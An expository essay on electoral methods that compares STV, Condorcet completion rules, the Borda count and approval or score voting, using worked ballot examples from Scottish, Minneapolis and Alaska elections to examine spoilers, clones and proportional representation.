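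Elimination only, which is STV without quotas or surplus transfers, elected the same winners as Scottish STV in 862 of the 1,070 elections with several seats. It had very few spoilers, which suggests that quotas and surplus transfers account for most of the spoilers under Scottish STV. But without surplus transfers, a group of voters can lose a seat that it has enough votes to win. Suppose there are two seats, 70 of 100 voters rank X first and a party colleague second, and the other 30 vote for Y. The 70 have enough votes for two quotas of 34, but Y wins the second seat under elimination only, because X's surplus isn't transferred to the colleague.

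Choosing the Condorcet committee also sacrifices proportionality. In one of Woodall's examples, scaled to 100 voters and two seats, 36 voters rank A first, 34 B and 30 C, and all rank D second. A and B each reach the quota, so any method that guarantees proportional representation must elect them. But D beats everyone head to head, and the Condorcet committee is A and D. Woodall therefore considers Condorcet's principle undesirable when there are several seats.

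To find out how many of the 66 spoilers under Scottish STV changed the winners through the quota, Brubach and colleagues deleted each one again but kept the original quota. In 15 cases the winners no longer changed. The other cases had no single cause. Vote-splitting explains some of them, but in 39 per cent of the 66 cases the spoiler's own first-choice supporters preferred the candidate who won to the one who would have won without the spoiler. Under Meek's version this was true in 8 per cent of 24 cases, or about two cases compared with about 26 under Scottish STV.

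Most of these elections were also very close. In five cases the two candidates who traded places belonged to the same party. In 27 of the other 61, they were the last two competing for the final seat and were less than one percentage point apart. In Highland council's Ward 7 in 2012, a Liberal Democrat stayed ahead of a Scottish National Party candidate by about a hundredth of a vote. Removing a Conservative who had 65 first-choice votes reverses that result.

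Brubach and colleagues construct ballots on which removing any loser except the first one eliminated replaces every winner. In the Scottish data, no spoiler under either form of STV came close to changing every winner.

### What happens when a candidate has a clone

Instant runoff is independent of clones, but STV with several seats is not. For multi-seat elections, Woodall split independence of clones into separate conditions. Clone-no-help requires that replacing a candidate with clones never makes a losing candidate outside the clone set win, and clone-no-harm requires that it never makes a winning one lose. STV fails both, as these 60 ballots for two seats show.

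| Voters | Ranking with the clone X′ | Ranking without it |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | X, X′, A | X, A |
| 11 | X′, X, A | X, A |
| 10 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 12 | B, C | B, C |
| 14 | C | C |

The quota is 21. Without the clone, X wins at once with 24 votes and passes a surplus of three to A. This puts A ahead of B, so B is eliminated and C wins the second seat. With the clone, neither X nor X′ reaches the quota at first, so A receives no surplus. A is eliminated, and A's ballots elect B. X′ is eliminated next, and its ballots elect X. Adding the clone therefore changes the other winner from C to B, while X still wins a seat.

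Woodall thought clone-no-help sensible but proved that clone-no-harm conflicts with proportional representation. Suppose X and Y are the only candidates for two seats, and X has 70 first choices and Y has 30. Both win. If a clone of X then joins and the two split X's first choices equally, each has 35, which exceeds the quota of 34, and Y loses. The clone harmed Y only because X's 70 supporters had enough votes to fill two seats but previously had only one candidate.

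Brubach and colleagues tested how often clones matter by adding artificial ones to the Scottish ballots. For each candidate in turn, they inserted a copy next to the original on every ballot that ranked that candidate. They placed the copy below the original on every ballot in one test, above it on 10 per cent of ballots in a second, and above it on 50 per cent in a third. The table counts the elections, out of 999, in which at least one clone had a given effect. The first column of results uses copies always below the original, and the other two use copies above it on half the ballots.

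| Method | A losing original wins, its clone loses | A winning original and its clone both lose | A winning original and its clone both win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish STV | 0 | 0 | 259 |
| Meek STV | 0 | 0 | 320 |
| Single non-transferable vote | 0 | 793 | 301 |
| Condorcet committee | 2 | 0 | 988 |
| Borda, strict | 223 | 104 | 970 |
| Borda, generous | 770 | 0 | 998 |

Under both forms of STV, no clone of any strength made a losing original win or a winning one lose. A party therefore couldn't have got a losing candidate elected by nominating a weaker copy, as it often could under the Borda count, or defeated a rival by finding someone to imitate them. Changes like the one from C to B in Woodall's example occurred in 12 to 36 elections under Scottish STV and 3 to 11 under Meek's version, depending on the clone's strength. They would be hard to exploit because the seat moves between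 two candidates other than the original and its clone.

The large numbers in the last column are less worrying for STV than they look, because a clone that wins a seat is not a spoiler, and many Scottish parties had more votes than their candidates needed. In 32 elections, a party's only candidate had more than 1.75 quotas of first choices. In another 25 cases, a party's two candidates together had more than 2.5 quotas.

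### Whether the spoilers harm proportional representation

A spoiler can change the winners without leaving any large group of voters unrepresented. To check for this, Brubach and colleagues tested the winners with and without the spoiler in each of the 66 cases against three conditions. The first applies when a group of voters all rank the same set of candidates above everyone else. If the group is large enough for a certain number of seats, at least that many candidates from the set must win, or all of them if the set is smaller. The second forbids results in which a quota of voters all prefer the same loser to every winner. The third protects large groups who agree on a candidate without having identical rankings.

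Both sets of winners passed every test in all 66 cases, on the original ballots and on those without the spoiler. Passing was not automatic, because Scottish STV guarantees only the first condition, and in most of these elections fewer than half of the possible sets of winners satisfy the second. Brubach and colleagues conclude that the spoilers are not a failure of proportional representation.

That is a good answer to anyone who thinks spoilers leave large groups without a councillor. It is less useful for judging who deserved the last seat, because conditions about groups as large as a quota rarely settle a contest between two candidates who are both below the quota. In Inverleith, Bandel and Wood were each at least 300 votes below it when Wood was eliminated. Electing either would have met the conditions, but a Green and a Liberal Democrat may vote differently on the council. In some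 of the other cases, a party lost one of its two seats because of the spoiler.

All of these ballots come from elections under Scottish STV. Brubach and colleagues expect voters and parties to behave much the same under Meek's version, so the fall from 49 elections with spoilers to 24 is the most dependable comparison in the study. Other methods would give voters and parties different incentives. Under the single non-transferable vote, a party risks losing a seat if a second candidate takes half of the first one's votes, so it would probably nominate more cautiously than Scottish parties do. The study's count of 105 elections with spoilers under that method may therefore be higher than if the elections had actually used it.

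## The case for comparing options in pairs

For a single office, many voting theorists think the Condorcet winner should be elected whenever one exists. Foley and Maskin base their argument on majority rule, because if any other option wins, more voters prefer the Condorcet winner to it than the reverse. They report that James Madison, late in life, thought this kind of head-to-head count necessary to elect "the real preference of the Voters". *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) adds that a majority acting together could overthrow any other winner. Filling several seats by head-to-head comparison, however, conflicts with proportional representation.

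Foley and Maskin also value compromise. When options lie along a line, the Condorcet winner is the median voter's favourite, so a candidate gains by appealing to both sides. They expect this to reduce polarisation in American politics. They also argue that if the serious choice is between two candidates, voters' opinions of a third should not decide it.

### Why a spoiler needs a cycle

A Condorcet winner beats every other option head to head, so under a Condorcet method it still wins after losing options are removed. Barring ties, a spoiler can therefore exist only when the ballots contain a majority cycle.

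A new option can create that cycle. Suppose W is the Condorcet winner and N enters. If W beats N, W still wins. If N beats everybody, N wins and is not a spoiler. Otherwise, N beats W but loses to some other option, S. Since W beats S, the three form a cycle. Here are the 100 ballots again, with a second compromise option added.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
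|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | L | N | C | R |
| 36 | R | N | C | L |
| 14 | C | L | N | R |
| 12 | C | R | L | N |

Supporters of L and R all prefer N to C, so N beats C by 74 to 26. But L beats N by 64 to 36, and C still beats L by 62 to 38. C is no longer the Condorcet winner, and every Condorcet method described below elects L. Adding N changed the winner from C to L, even though N lost and no voter changed their preference between C and L.

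### Three ways to settle a cycle

A Condorcet method needs a completion rule to choose a winner when there is no Condorcet winner. Theorists keep inventing new ones. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026), for example, adapts an algorithm for ranking web pages. Three of the best-known rules rely on the idea that a group should overrule small majorities before large ones.

Ranked pairs, from Tideman's 1987 paper on clones, lists all head-to-head wins from the largest margin to the smallest. It then goes down the list and accepts each win unless that win would complete a cycle with wins already accepted. The accepted wins rank the options, and the top one is elected.

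Markus Schulze proposed his method in 1997. It compares chains of wins, such as X beating Y and Y beating Z. A chain's strength is the smallest margin of victory in it. X ranks above Z if the strongest chain from X to Z is stronger than the strongest chain from Z to X. An option wins if no other option ranks above it.

Split Cycle, which Holliday and Pacuit proposed, finds the win with the smallest margin in each cycle and discards all of these wins at once. Any option with no remaining losses is a winner. At least one option always wins, because no cycles remain. If several options win, the group needs a tiebreaker.

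### Minneapolis Ward 2 in 2021

A city council election in Minneapolis is the only one in Graham-Squire and McCune's database without a Condorcet winner. These are the ballots after all but three candidates were eliminated.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 801 | Gordon | Arab |
| 1,177 | Gordon | Worlobah |
| 822 | Gordon | – |
| 908 | Arab | Gordon |
| 756 | Arab | Worlobah |
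| 1,572 | Arab | – |
| 1,299 | Worlobah | Gordon |
| 1,088 | Worlobah | Arab |
| 492 | Worlobah | – |

Arab beats Gordon by 225 votes (4,324 to 4,099), Gordon beats Worlobah by 73 (3,708 to 3,635), and Worlobah beats Arab by 19 (4,056 to 4,037). The city used instant runoff, which eliminated Gordon for having the fewest first choices. Worlobah then won the final round against Arab by those 19 votes.

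Ranked pairs, Schulze's method and Split Cycle all elect Arab. Ranked pairs accepts Arab's win over Gordon, then Gordon's over Worlobah, and skips Worlobah's over Arab because it would complete the cycle. Under Schulze's method, the chain from Arab through Gordon to Worlobah has a strength of 73, against 19 for Worlobah's direct win over Arab. Arab's direct win over Gordon has a strength of 225, against 19 for the chain from Gordon through Worlobah to Arab. Split Cycle discards Worlobah's 19-vote win, which leaves Arab as the only candidate without a loss.

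*Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (Holliday, 2025) describes the principle of choosing the candidate closest to being a Condorcet winner. That principle favors Arab, who would have become one if ten voters had reversed their order of Arab and Worlobah. Worlobah needed 37 such reversals against Gordon, and Gordon needed 113 against Arab. A completion rule that instead falls back on instant runoff when there is no Condorcet winner would have elected Worlobah.

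The cycle may not have existed in voters' full preferences. The 822 voters who ranked only Gordon expressed no preference between Worlobah and Arab. If 20 more of them preferred Arab than Worlobah, complete ballots from them would have made Arab the Condorcet winner.

The same ballots show another advantage of the three Condorcet methods. Graham-Squire and McCune find that Worlobah would have lost if 456 voters who ranked Arab first and Worlobah second had moved Worlobah to the top. Arab would have been eliminated first, and Gordon would have beaten Worlobah in the final round. Under ranked pairs, Schulze's method and Split Cycle, moving the winner up on some ballots can never make it lose.

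### Who counts as a spoiler in a cycle

The Minneapolis ballots produce a spoiler in the broad sense whether Worlobah or Arab wins. Worlobah won the actual count, but Gordon would have won if Arab had been removed. If a Condorcet method had elected Arab, removing Gordon would have made Worlobah win.

Holliday and Pacuit's narrower definition of a spoiler requires a majority to prefer the harmed option to the spoiler. By this definition, Gordon is not a spoiler for Worlobah, whom Gordon beats by 73 votes, and Arab is not a spoiler for Gordon, whom Arab beats by 225. Holliday and Pacuit call a method immune to spoilers if it never allows one in this narrower sense.

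In their view, Gordon's win over Worlobah is a real reason not to elect Worlobah. A supporter of Worlobah could reply that Arab also loses to someone. Every candidate in a cycle does, so the case for Arab has to rest on the size of the defeats. The narrower definition only explains why Gordon's effect on the result needn't be a fault.

Suppose there are three options, no ties, and a method that elects the majority's choice whenever only two options run. Such a method is immune to spoilers in the narrower sense exactly when it elects every Condorcet winner. If a Condorcet winner loses, the other loser is always a spoiler, as R was for C. In a three-option cycle, removing a loser can change the winner, but that loser always beats the option that would gain, so it isn't a spoiler in this sense. By this test, the Burlington and Alaska elections are reasons to prefer a Condorcet method to instant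 runoff, but the Minneapolis election is not.

### How a fifth option can change the winner

With more options, some Condorcet methods allow spoilers even in the narrower sense. The margins below follow the pattern of Holliday and Pacuit's counterexample for ranked pairs. For any list of margins that are all even numbers, there is a set of ballots that produces it.

| Head-to-head win | Margin | Ranked pairs without U | Ranked pairs with U |
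|---|---|---|---|
| S over U | 20 | – | Accepted |
| U over Q | 18 | – | Accepted |
| P over Q | 16 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Q over S | 14 | Accepted | Skipped |
| S over T | 12 | Accepted | Accepted |
| T over P | 10 | Skipped | Accepted |
| U over T | 8 | – | Accepted |
| P over U | 6 | – | Skipped |
| T over Q | 4 | Skipped | Accepted |
| S over P | 2 | Skipped | Accepted |

Without U, ranked pairs puts the options in the order P, Q, S, T, and P wins. When U enters, S beats U and U beats Q, so Q's win over S is skipped. P ranked above S and T only because of that win. The new order is S, U, T, P, Q, and S wins. P beats U head to head and U doesn't win, so U is a spoiler for P even in the narrower sense.

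Schulze's method elects P with or without U, but Holliday and Pacuit prove that it fails the same test on other ballots. They also object to how it reaches results like this one. It ranks only P above S, through the chain from P to Q to S, even though S beats P in their direct comparison. Holliday and Pacuit doubt that S's supporters would accept losing to an option that S had beaten.

Under Split Cycle, P wins alone without U and ties with S once U enters. A new option can add cycles but cannot remove existing ones, so any loss that Split Cycle discarded before is still discarded. An option with no remaining losses will therefore still have none, unless it loses to the new option. This makes Split Cycle immune to spoilers.

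This protection leads to more ties. For simulated elections with very large electorates, Holliday and Pacuit estimate an average of 1.01 Split Cycle winners with four options, 1.16 with ten and 1.62 with thirty. In the example, a tiebreaker could still choose S, so P has only a chance of winning, but Holliday and Pacuit think this is better than excluding P. In their simulations with seven options, Schulze's method sometimes chose fewer winners than Split Cycle. In more than half of those cases, adding a newcomer had eliminated an option that beats the newcomer head to head.

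### Why minimax fails with clones

Minimax, an older and simpler Condorcet method, elects the option whose worst head-to-head loss is smallest. It also elects Arab on the Minneapolis ballots. Clones can make it fail badly, as in the following example with 99 ballots.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | X1 | X2 | X3 | Y |
| 18 | X2 | X3 | X1 | Y |
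| 18 | X3 | X1 | X2 | Y |
| 15 | Y | X1 | X2 | X3 |
| 15 | Y | X2 | X3 | X1 |
| 15 | Y | X3 | X1 | X2 |

If only one of the clones runs, it beats Y by 54 to 45. If all three run, each still beats Y by nine votes but loses to another clone by 33. Minimax elects Y because its worst loss is the smallest, even though Y loses to every other option. The 54 voters who prefer the clones to Y are defeated because they disagree about which clone is best.

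*The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) lists two other complaints about minimax, and these ballots illustrate both. John Smith objected that minimax can choose a winner from outside the top group, meaning the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it. Here that group is the three clones, but Y wins. Donald Saari objected that minimax can choose the same option when every voter's ranking is reversed. Y also wins on the reversed ballots, so under minimax it is both the best option and the worst.

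Y loses here under ranked pairs, Schulze's method and Split Cycle. It belongs to no cycle, so its losses still count despite the cycle among the clones. Schulze's method and Split Cycle are fully independent of clones. Schulze describes his method as a slight modification of minimax and cites random simulations in which the two agreed almost 99 per cent of the time.

### How Zavist and Tideman repaired ranked pairs

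In 1987, Tideman proved that ranked pairs is independent of clones except possibly when some margins are zero or equal. *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) showed that independence can fail in those cases. The original method accepted as a winner any option that would win under some ordering of the tied margins. The paper gives an example with nine voters and seven options, two of which are clones. One of the other options can win if the tie-break puts one clone near the top of the final order and the other near the bottom, because each clone then makes the count skip one of that option's two losses. With only one of the clones in the election, the count cannot skip both losses, so the option can no longer win.

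Zavist and Tideman fix this by using one voter's ranking to break ties. The count sorts tied pairs by where this voter ranks the higher of the two options in each pair, and then by where the voter ranks the other. Because no voter ranks another option between clones, this tie-break never separates them either. They prove that ranked pairs is then completely independent of clones.

The voter who breaks the ties has more influence than anyone else. This rarely matters in a large electorate, where equal margins are unusual, but it matters more often in committees. If nine voters rank all seven options, each of the 21 pairs has a margin of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, so some margins must be equal. Tideman later suggested accepting every option that wins with at least one voter as the tie-breaker. According to Holliday and Pacuit, this treats voters equally and keeps full independence of clones, although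 it can leave more than one winner.

Zavist and Tideman accept that independence of clones is a modest aim. They would like a method's choices to be consistent across every possible list of options, but cycles make that impossible for any practical method. They therefore settle for independence of clones, a limited form of that consistency that some methods can provide.

### Choosing the right clone

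Independence of clones doesn't determine which member of a winning group of clones should be elected. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, study a stricter condition, composition consistency, which Gilbert Laffond and colleagues introduced in 1996. It requires that running a method on all the options at once give the same result as running it in two steps. The first step treats each group of clones as a single option and finds the winning group, and the second applies the method to the members of that group alone.

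Instant runoff fails the test on these 12 ballots, on which X and X′ are clones.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | X | X′ | Y | Z |
| 2 | X′ | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | Y | Z | X′ | X |
| 3 | Z | X′ | X | Y |

X′ has the fewest first choices and is eliminated first, followed by Z. X then beats Y by 8 to 4. The right group has won, but nine of the 12 voters prefer X′ to X. Which member of the group wins could matter most to a party choosing between two of its own candidates, or a committee choosing between two drafts of a motion.

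All three Condorcet methods choose X′ here, but Schulze's method and Split Cycle fail the test on other ballots. Berker and colleagues give an example with 15 voters in which one clone beats the other 8 to 7. Both clones beat a first outsider by 7 votes, the first outsider beats a second by 5, and the second beats both clones by 3. The one-vote win between the clones is therefore the smallest margin in a cycle that includes both outsiders. Split Cycle discards that win, so the clones tie. They also tie under Schulze's method, even though a majority prefers one to the other.

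Ranked pairs always meets the condition when a fixed voter breaks ties, but Tideman's later version, which treats all voters equally, does not. Berker and colleagues also show how to convert any method that treats the options alike into one that meets the condition, by choosing first among groups of clones and then within the winning group. If the original method always elects a Condorcet winner when one exists, so does the converted method. However, moving an option up a ballot can then make it lose, because the change may break up a group of clones. The condition also offers no guarantee once a single voter ranks another option between two near-duplicates, because they no longer count as clones.

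### Winners with few first choices

Supporters of instant runoff object that a Condorcet winner may be few people's favourite. Sightline (2017) says that being the Condorcet winner does not necessarily mean having the most support. *Why the Condorcet criterion is less important than it seems* (Slatky, 2010), published by FairVote, describes such a candidate as one who "theoretically" would win every one-on-one race. A little-known compromise candidate might indeed lose second-choice support under the scrutiny of a two-person campaign. But the final round of instant runoff also compares two candidates using ballots cast in a larger race.

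Foley and Maskin answer with the 2022 Senate election in Ohio. The Republican senator Rob Portman did not run again, and JD Vance beat the Democrat Tim Ryan. They guess that if Portman had run as an independent, 46 per cent of voters would have put Vance first, 38 per cent Ryan and 16 per cent Portman. Instant runoff would have eliminated Portman. But on the rankings they assume, Portman beats Vance by 54 to 46 and Ryan by 62 to 38 head to head. Electing Vance or Ryan would therefore mean rejecting a candidate whom a majority preferred to the winner.

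They made up these rankings, so the example shows what could happen rather than what voters wanted. They also use it to argue that past ballots understate how much the methods differ, because candidates like Portman stay out of races they expect to lose.

Foley and Maskin blame plurality for making Americans think too much about first choices. They propose a primary that sends three candidates to the general election, where voters would mark which candidate they prefer in each of the three pairs, without recording a first choice. This ballot might also reduce the problem of incomplete rankings, which removed most of the moderating effect of Condorcet methods in simulations by McCune and colleagues. But it becomes unwieldy as the list grows, since four options make six pairs and ten make 45. Voters could also give circular answers, which a ranking does not allow.

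None of this answers the objection that pairwise comparisons ignore how strongly voters feel. A majority of 54 per cent may prefer Portman only slightly while the other 46 per cent strongly prefer the opponent, but the head-to-head totals would be the same if both groups felt equally strongly.

### Whether voters could follow the count

Poundstone, whom Holliday quotes, says that explaining Condorcet methods beyond the basic idea makes "Non-Ph.D.s run screaming for the exits". Most of the difficulty lies in the completion rule, which picks a winner when no candidate beats all the others. When there is a Condorcet winner, officials only need to publish a table showing that one candidate beat each of the others. They can compile it by adding up the head-to-head totals from each polling place. Under instant runoff, they cannot decide whom to eliminate until they have the first choices from every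 polling place.

For three candidates, the completion rule can also be short. If there is no Condorcet winner and no margins tie, ranked pairs, Schulze's method, Split Cycle and minimax all elect the candidate with the smallest loss. Foley and Maskin think cycles are so uncommon that the choice of rule matters little, except for discouraging strategic voting.

Holliday proposes a rule for elections with four or five candidates, such as Alaska's, where a primary first reduces the field to four. It elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins or, if several tie, the one among them with the smallest loss. The rule takes one sentence to explain, and Holliday proves that it is immune to spoilers in the narrower sense.

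It is not independent of clones, though, as the Minneapolis ballots show. The rule elects Arab, because each candidate has one win and Arab has the smallest loss. Now suppose a copy of Worlobah runs, and every voter who ranked Worlobah puts the copy immediately below. Gordon beats Worlobah and the copy, and Worlobah beats Arab and the copy, so each has two wins. Arab still has only one and can no longer win. Worlobah's loss of 73 is smaller than Gordon's loss of 225, so Worlobah wins. Ranked pairs, Schulze's method and Split Cycle would still elect Arab.

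Holliday considers complicated rules acceptable for clubs and professional associations but wants simpler ones for political elections. Members of many organisations already accept Schulze's method, though few of them could do the count by hand. Debian's developers adopted it in 2003 by 144 votes to 16, and the Spanish town of Silla, with about 20,000 inhabitants, adopted it for referendums in 2016. Schulze counts more than 200 organisations using it by October 2026, with over four million members in total. A group that lets members add near-copies of existing motions has a good reason to choose one of these more complicated rules, since a copy could decide the result under the simpler one.

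## The case for points and ratings

Defenders of points and ratings want the result to reflect how strongly voters feel about the options, which head-to-head comparisons ignore. The Borda count uses an option's position in each voter's ranking as a measure of that strength, while rating ballots let voters state it directly.

### Saari's case for the Borda count

In *Selecting a voting method*, Saari (2022) argues that comparing options two at a time throws away information. His example has 30 voters and six candidates. Ten voters rank the candidates Ann, Barb, Connie, Deanna, Elaine, Fred. Another ten use the same order but put Ann last. The remaining ten rank them Connie, Deanna, Elaine, Fred, Ann, Barb.

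Every voter prefers Connie, Deanna and Elaine to Fred. But if Deanna first faces Elaine, and each winner then faces Connie, Barb, Ann and Fred in that order, Fred wins the last vote by 20 to 10. The Borda count, which uses every pairwise comparison, gives Connie 120 points and Fred 30. This is a good argument against voting in sequence, but not against ranked pairs, Schulze's method or Split Cycle. Under all three, Connie's unanimous win over Fred prevents him from being elected.

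Another of Saari's arguments does apply to those methods. *Prof. Donald G. Saari and his (sometimes wrong or wrongheaded) statements*, a page by supporters of rating ballots, quotes a summary of it from 2000. Saari thinks two ballots in exactly opposite orders should cancel out, and so should three ballots that form Condorcet's cycle. Suppose a method gives 1 point for first place, s for second and 0 for third. The three ballots in a cycle always cancel out, because each option gets 1 + s points. The opposite ballots X, Y, Z and Z, Y, X give X and Z 1 point each and Y 2s points, so they cancel out only if s is a half, as in the Borda count.

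Under a Condorcet method, adding ballots that form a cycle can change the winner. Suppose five voters rank A, B, C and four rank B, A, C. A wins under both a Condorcet method and the Borda count. Now add two voters for each of the rankings A, C, B; C, B, A; and B, A, C. Each option gains six Borda points, so A still wins the Borda count, by 20 to 19. But B now beats A head to head by 8 to 7 and becomes the Condorcet winner. A supporter of majority rule can answer that four of the six new voters prefer B to A, and that the group need not ignore them.

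### Maskin's weaker form of IIA

Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) rules out the Borda count, but Maskin proposes a modified condition that allows it. Under his condition, the group must order options X and Y the same way in two profiles if each voter orders them the same way in both and ranks the same number of options between them in both. Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) suggests calling this "middle IIA".

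Suppose 45 voters rank X, Z, Y and 55 rank Y, X, Z. X wins the Borda count with 145 points to Y's 110. If the 45 move Z to last place, Y gains 45 points and wins by 155 to 145, although nobody has changed their order of X and Y. The original IIA forbids this reversal, but Maskin's version allows it because Z has moved out from between X and Y.

He argues that when a voter ranks an option between two others, this is evidence of a wider gap between those two. Suppose a voter values three options at r, t and s, from highest to lowest, and an observer does not know which option has which value. If Z ranks between X and Y, the gap between X and Y is r − s. The gap is smaller if Z ranks above both (t − s) or below both (r − t). So on average, voters who rank something between X and Y care more about the difference between X and Y. The observer can infer this without asking voters how strongly they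 feel.

Maskin's theorem concerns counts that rank all the options for every possible profile of strict rankings, in an electorate so large that he treats it as a continuum. The Borda count is the only continuous count of this kind that satisfies modified IIA and the following four conditions.

- Anonymity: exchanging ballots among voters changes nothing.
- Neutrality: if the options trade places on every ballot, they trade places in the group's ranking too.
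- Positive responsiveness: if X overtakes Y on some ballots and no other change favours Y, X does not lose ground to Y in the group's ranking, and a tie between them becomes a lead for X.
- Ranking consistency: if separate groups of voters all produce the same ranking without ties, the option at the top of it also comes top when they vote together.

Continuity means that if the group ranks X at least as high as Y on every profile in a series that approaches a final profile, it also does so on the final profile.

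Borda's equal steps can be derived in a special case where voters use only the three rankings in Condorcet's cycle: XYZ, YZX and ZXY. If a third of voters choose each, X and Y must tie, because by symmetry any lead of X over Y would also put Y over Z and Z over X, which is impossible. XYZ and ZXY both put X one place above Y, so under modified IIA only their combined share matters to the comparison of X and Y. X therefore ties with Y whenever that share is two thirds and, by positive responsiveness, leads if it is larger. The other third of voters put Y two places above X, so a one-place lead on two ballots counts as much as a two-place lead on one, as in the Borda count.

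Maskin regards ranking consistency as a very mild condition, but the general theorem needs it. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs other counts for three options that satisfy modified IIA, anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend Maskin's result to a finite number of voters by adding the condition that small changes in preferences must not have too large an effect. Maskin does not conclude that governments should adopt the Borda count. For political elections, he and Foley prefer Condorcet voting because it can be made more resistant to strategic voting.

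### What a duplicate does to a Borda count

Suppose 60 voters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, so A wins. Then somebody adds B2, a copy of B that every voter ranks just below B. The 60 voters rank A, B, B2 and the 40 rank B, B2, A. With two points for first place, one for second and none for third, A gets 120 points, B gets 60 + 80 = 140, and B2 gets 40. B wins, although 60 per cent of voters still rank A first.

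A's supporters can respond with copies of their own.

| Versions of A | Versions of B | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 2 | 120 | 140 |
| 2 | 2 | 220 | 180 |
| 2 | 3 | 280 | 280 |
| 2 | 4 | 340 | 380 |

A side wins if its number of voters times the number of versions of its option is larger than the other side's. In the second row, for example, B wins because 40 × 2 is more than 60 × 1. Adding one copy of B therefore overturns any majority for A smaller than two thirds, and adding two copies overturns any majority smaller than three quarters. Crooked Timber's *The Borda voting system is fatally defective* (2004) describes the resulting race between two parties to add candidates and concludes that an election would have to restrict who can stand. Deciding who can stand would then in effect be a first round of the election.

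Maskin argues that modified IIA prevents spoilers, but by spoilers he means options that do harm when voters move them from the bottom of their ballots to the top. Nobody ranks B2 first. It changes the result because 40 voters rank it between B and A, and modified IIA lets options ranked there count. His argument about strength of feeling also fails here. B2 is between B and A only because it is a copy of B, so its position doesn't show that those 40 voters care more than before. Maskin's observer knows nothing about the options. That may be reasonable for a group choosing its method in advance, but members who later add options know which ones they are copying.

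In *The Borda count and agenda manipulation*, Dummett (1998) doubts that people would often use this trick deliberately, but accepts that it reveals a defect. Each option on a ballot gets one point less than the option above it, however similar the two are, which penalises an option for being unlike the others. He proposes two ways to reduce the point difference between similar options, using the rankings to judge similarity. These often undo the effect of a duplicate, but not always.

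### Ballots that leave options out

A Borda count also needs a rule for options a voter leaves unranked. Saari once chaired a committee that had to fill four posts from more than 1,000 applicants. Each member ranked only four applicants, who earned 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and everybody accepted the result.

*An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* recounts 421 American elections under several such rules. In the table, a complete ballot for three candidates gives them 3, 2 and 1 points. A spoiler here can be one losing candidate or several removed together. The spoiler figures exclude elections with more than ten candidates.

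| Rule for unranked candidates | Points when a voter ranks only X, out of X, Y and Z | Elections with a spoiler | Elections where some voters could gain by ranking fewer candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the leftover points equally | 3, 1.5, 1.5 | 4.3% | 22.3% |
| Give them nothing | 3, 0, 0 | 3.3% | 46.6% |
| Give them nothing and reduce the points for ranked candidates | 1, 0, 0 | 9.6% | None |

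The winner in Alaska's House District 6 in 2022 depends on the rule for scoring unranked candidates. Sarah Vance had 52 per cent of first choices, and 3,907 of her 4,960 supporters ranked nobody else. She wins if unranked candidates get no points. If they share the leftover points, each of those 3,907 ballots gives Louis Flora 1.5 points, and Flora wins by 92.5 points. Flora also wins under the third rule, which cuts the value of each of those ballots to a single point. Under either rule that elects Flora, removing Ginger Bryant, who had under 4 per cent of first choices, would make Vance the winner.

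Giving unranked candidates no points can make the majority's choice lose even when only two candidates run. In a 2018 election in San Leandro, California, Aguilar had 11,902 first choices to Thomas's 11,358. But more of Thomas's supporters than Aguilar's left the other candidate off their ballots, so Thomas would have won on points, 30,286 to 30,226.

These three rules, and two others that give extra weight to high rankings, all chose the same winner in 384 of the 421 elections. All five would have elected Begich in Alaska's August 2022 special election and Montroll in Burlington, the Condorcet winners whom instant runoff eliminated. The choice of rule can matter more when many candidates run for several seats, as it did in the Scottish elections.

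### Scoring each option separately

Under approval voting, each voter approves as many options as they like, and the option with the most approvals wins. Under score voting, also called range voting, voters give each option a number, for example from 0 to 10, and the option with the highest total wins. In *Majority judgment*, Balinski and Laraki (2010) propose using verbal grades instead and comparing options by their median grade.

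Under all three methods, an option's result depends only on the marks that voters gave it. If the marks stay fixed, deleting any number of losers cannot change the winner. Arrow's theorem does not apply because it concerns rankings. The Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting, says the method stops the spoiler effect because voters can support every candidate they agree with. A duplicate is harmless too, since a voter can give B and B2 the same score without lowering A's.

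These methods avoid spoilers by giving up majority rule between two options. Suppose the 60 voters who prefer A score it 10 and B 9, while the other 40 score B 10 and A 0. B wins by 940 to 600, although a majority prefers A. Defenders think B should win because A's supporters lose very little. A group that insists on majority rule between two options cannot have the same protection against spoilers, because majority preferences can form cycles.

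### When voters adjust their scores

The guarantee holds for finished ballots, but voters might have marked them differently if the list of options had been different. In the 100-voter example, suppose that only L and C are running and that everyone approves the one they prefer. C wins by 62 to 38. When R enters, R's 36 supporters have to decide whether to still approve C as well as R, while everyone else approves only their favourite. If all 36 approve C, it keeps its 62 votes and wins. If none do, L wins with 38 to R's 36 and C's 26. To beat L, C needs approval from at least 13 of R's supporters.

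Recounting those last ballots without R still puts L ahead of C by 38 to 26, so R does not appear to be a spoiler. But C would win a new vote between the two. Ballot records alone therefore cannot show how much an extra option affects the result under approval voting.

The same thing happens with scores. Menton (2010), in *Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control*, studies a version of range voting that rescales each ballot so the voter's favourite gets the highest score and their least favourite gets zero. Here is his example with scores from 0 to 2.

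| Voters | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

X wins with 14 points to Y's 12 and Z's 8. If Z drops out, the last four voters' highest score is the 1 they gave Y, which Menton's count automatically stretches to 2. Y then beats X by 16 to 14, so Z was a spoiler. Under ordinary score voting, voters can stretch their scores themselves, and Menton notes that a voter who wants as much influence as possible always would.

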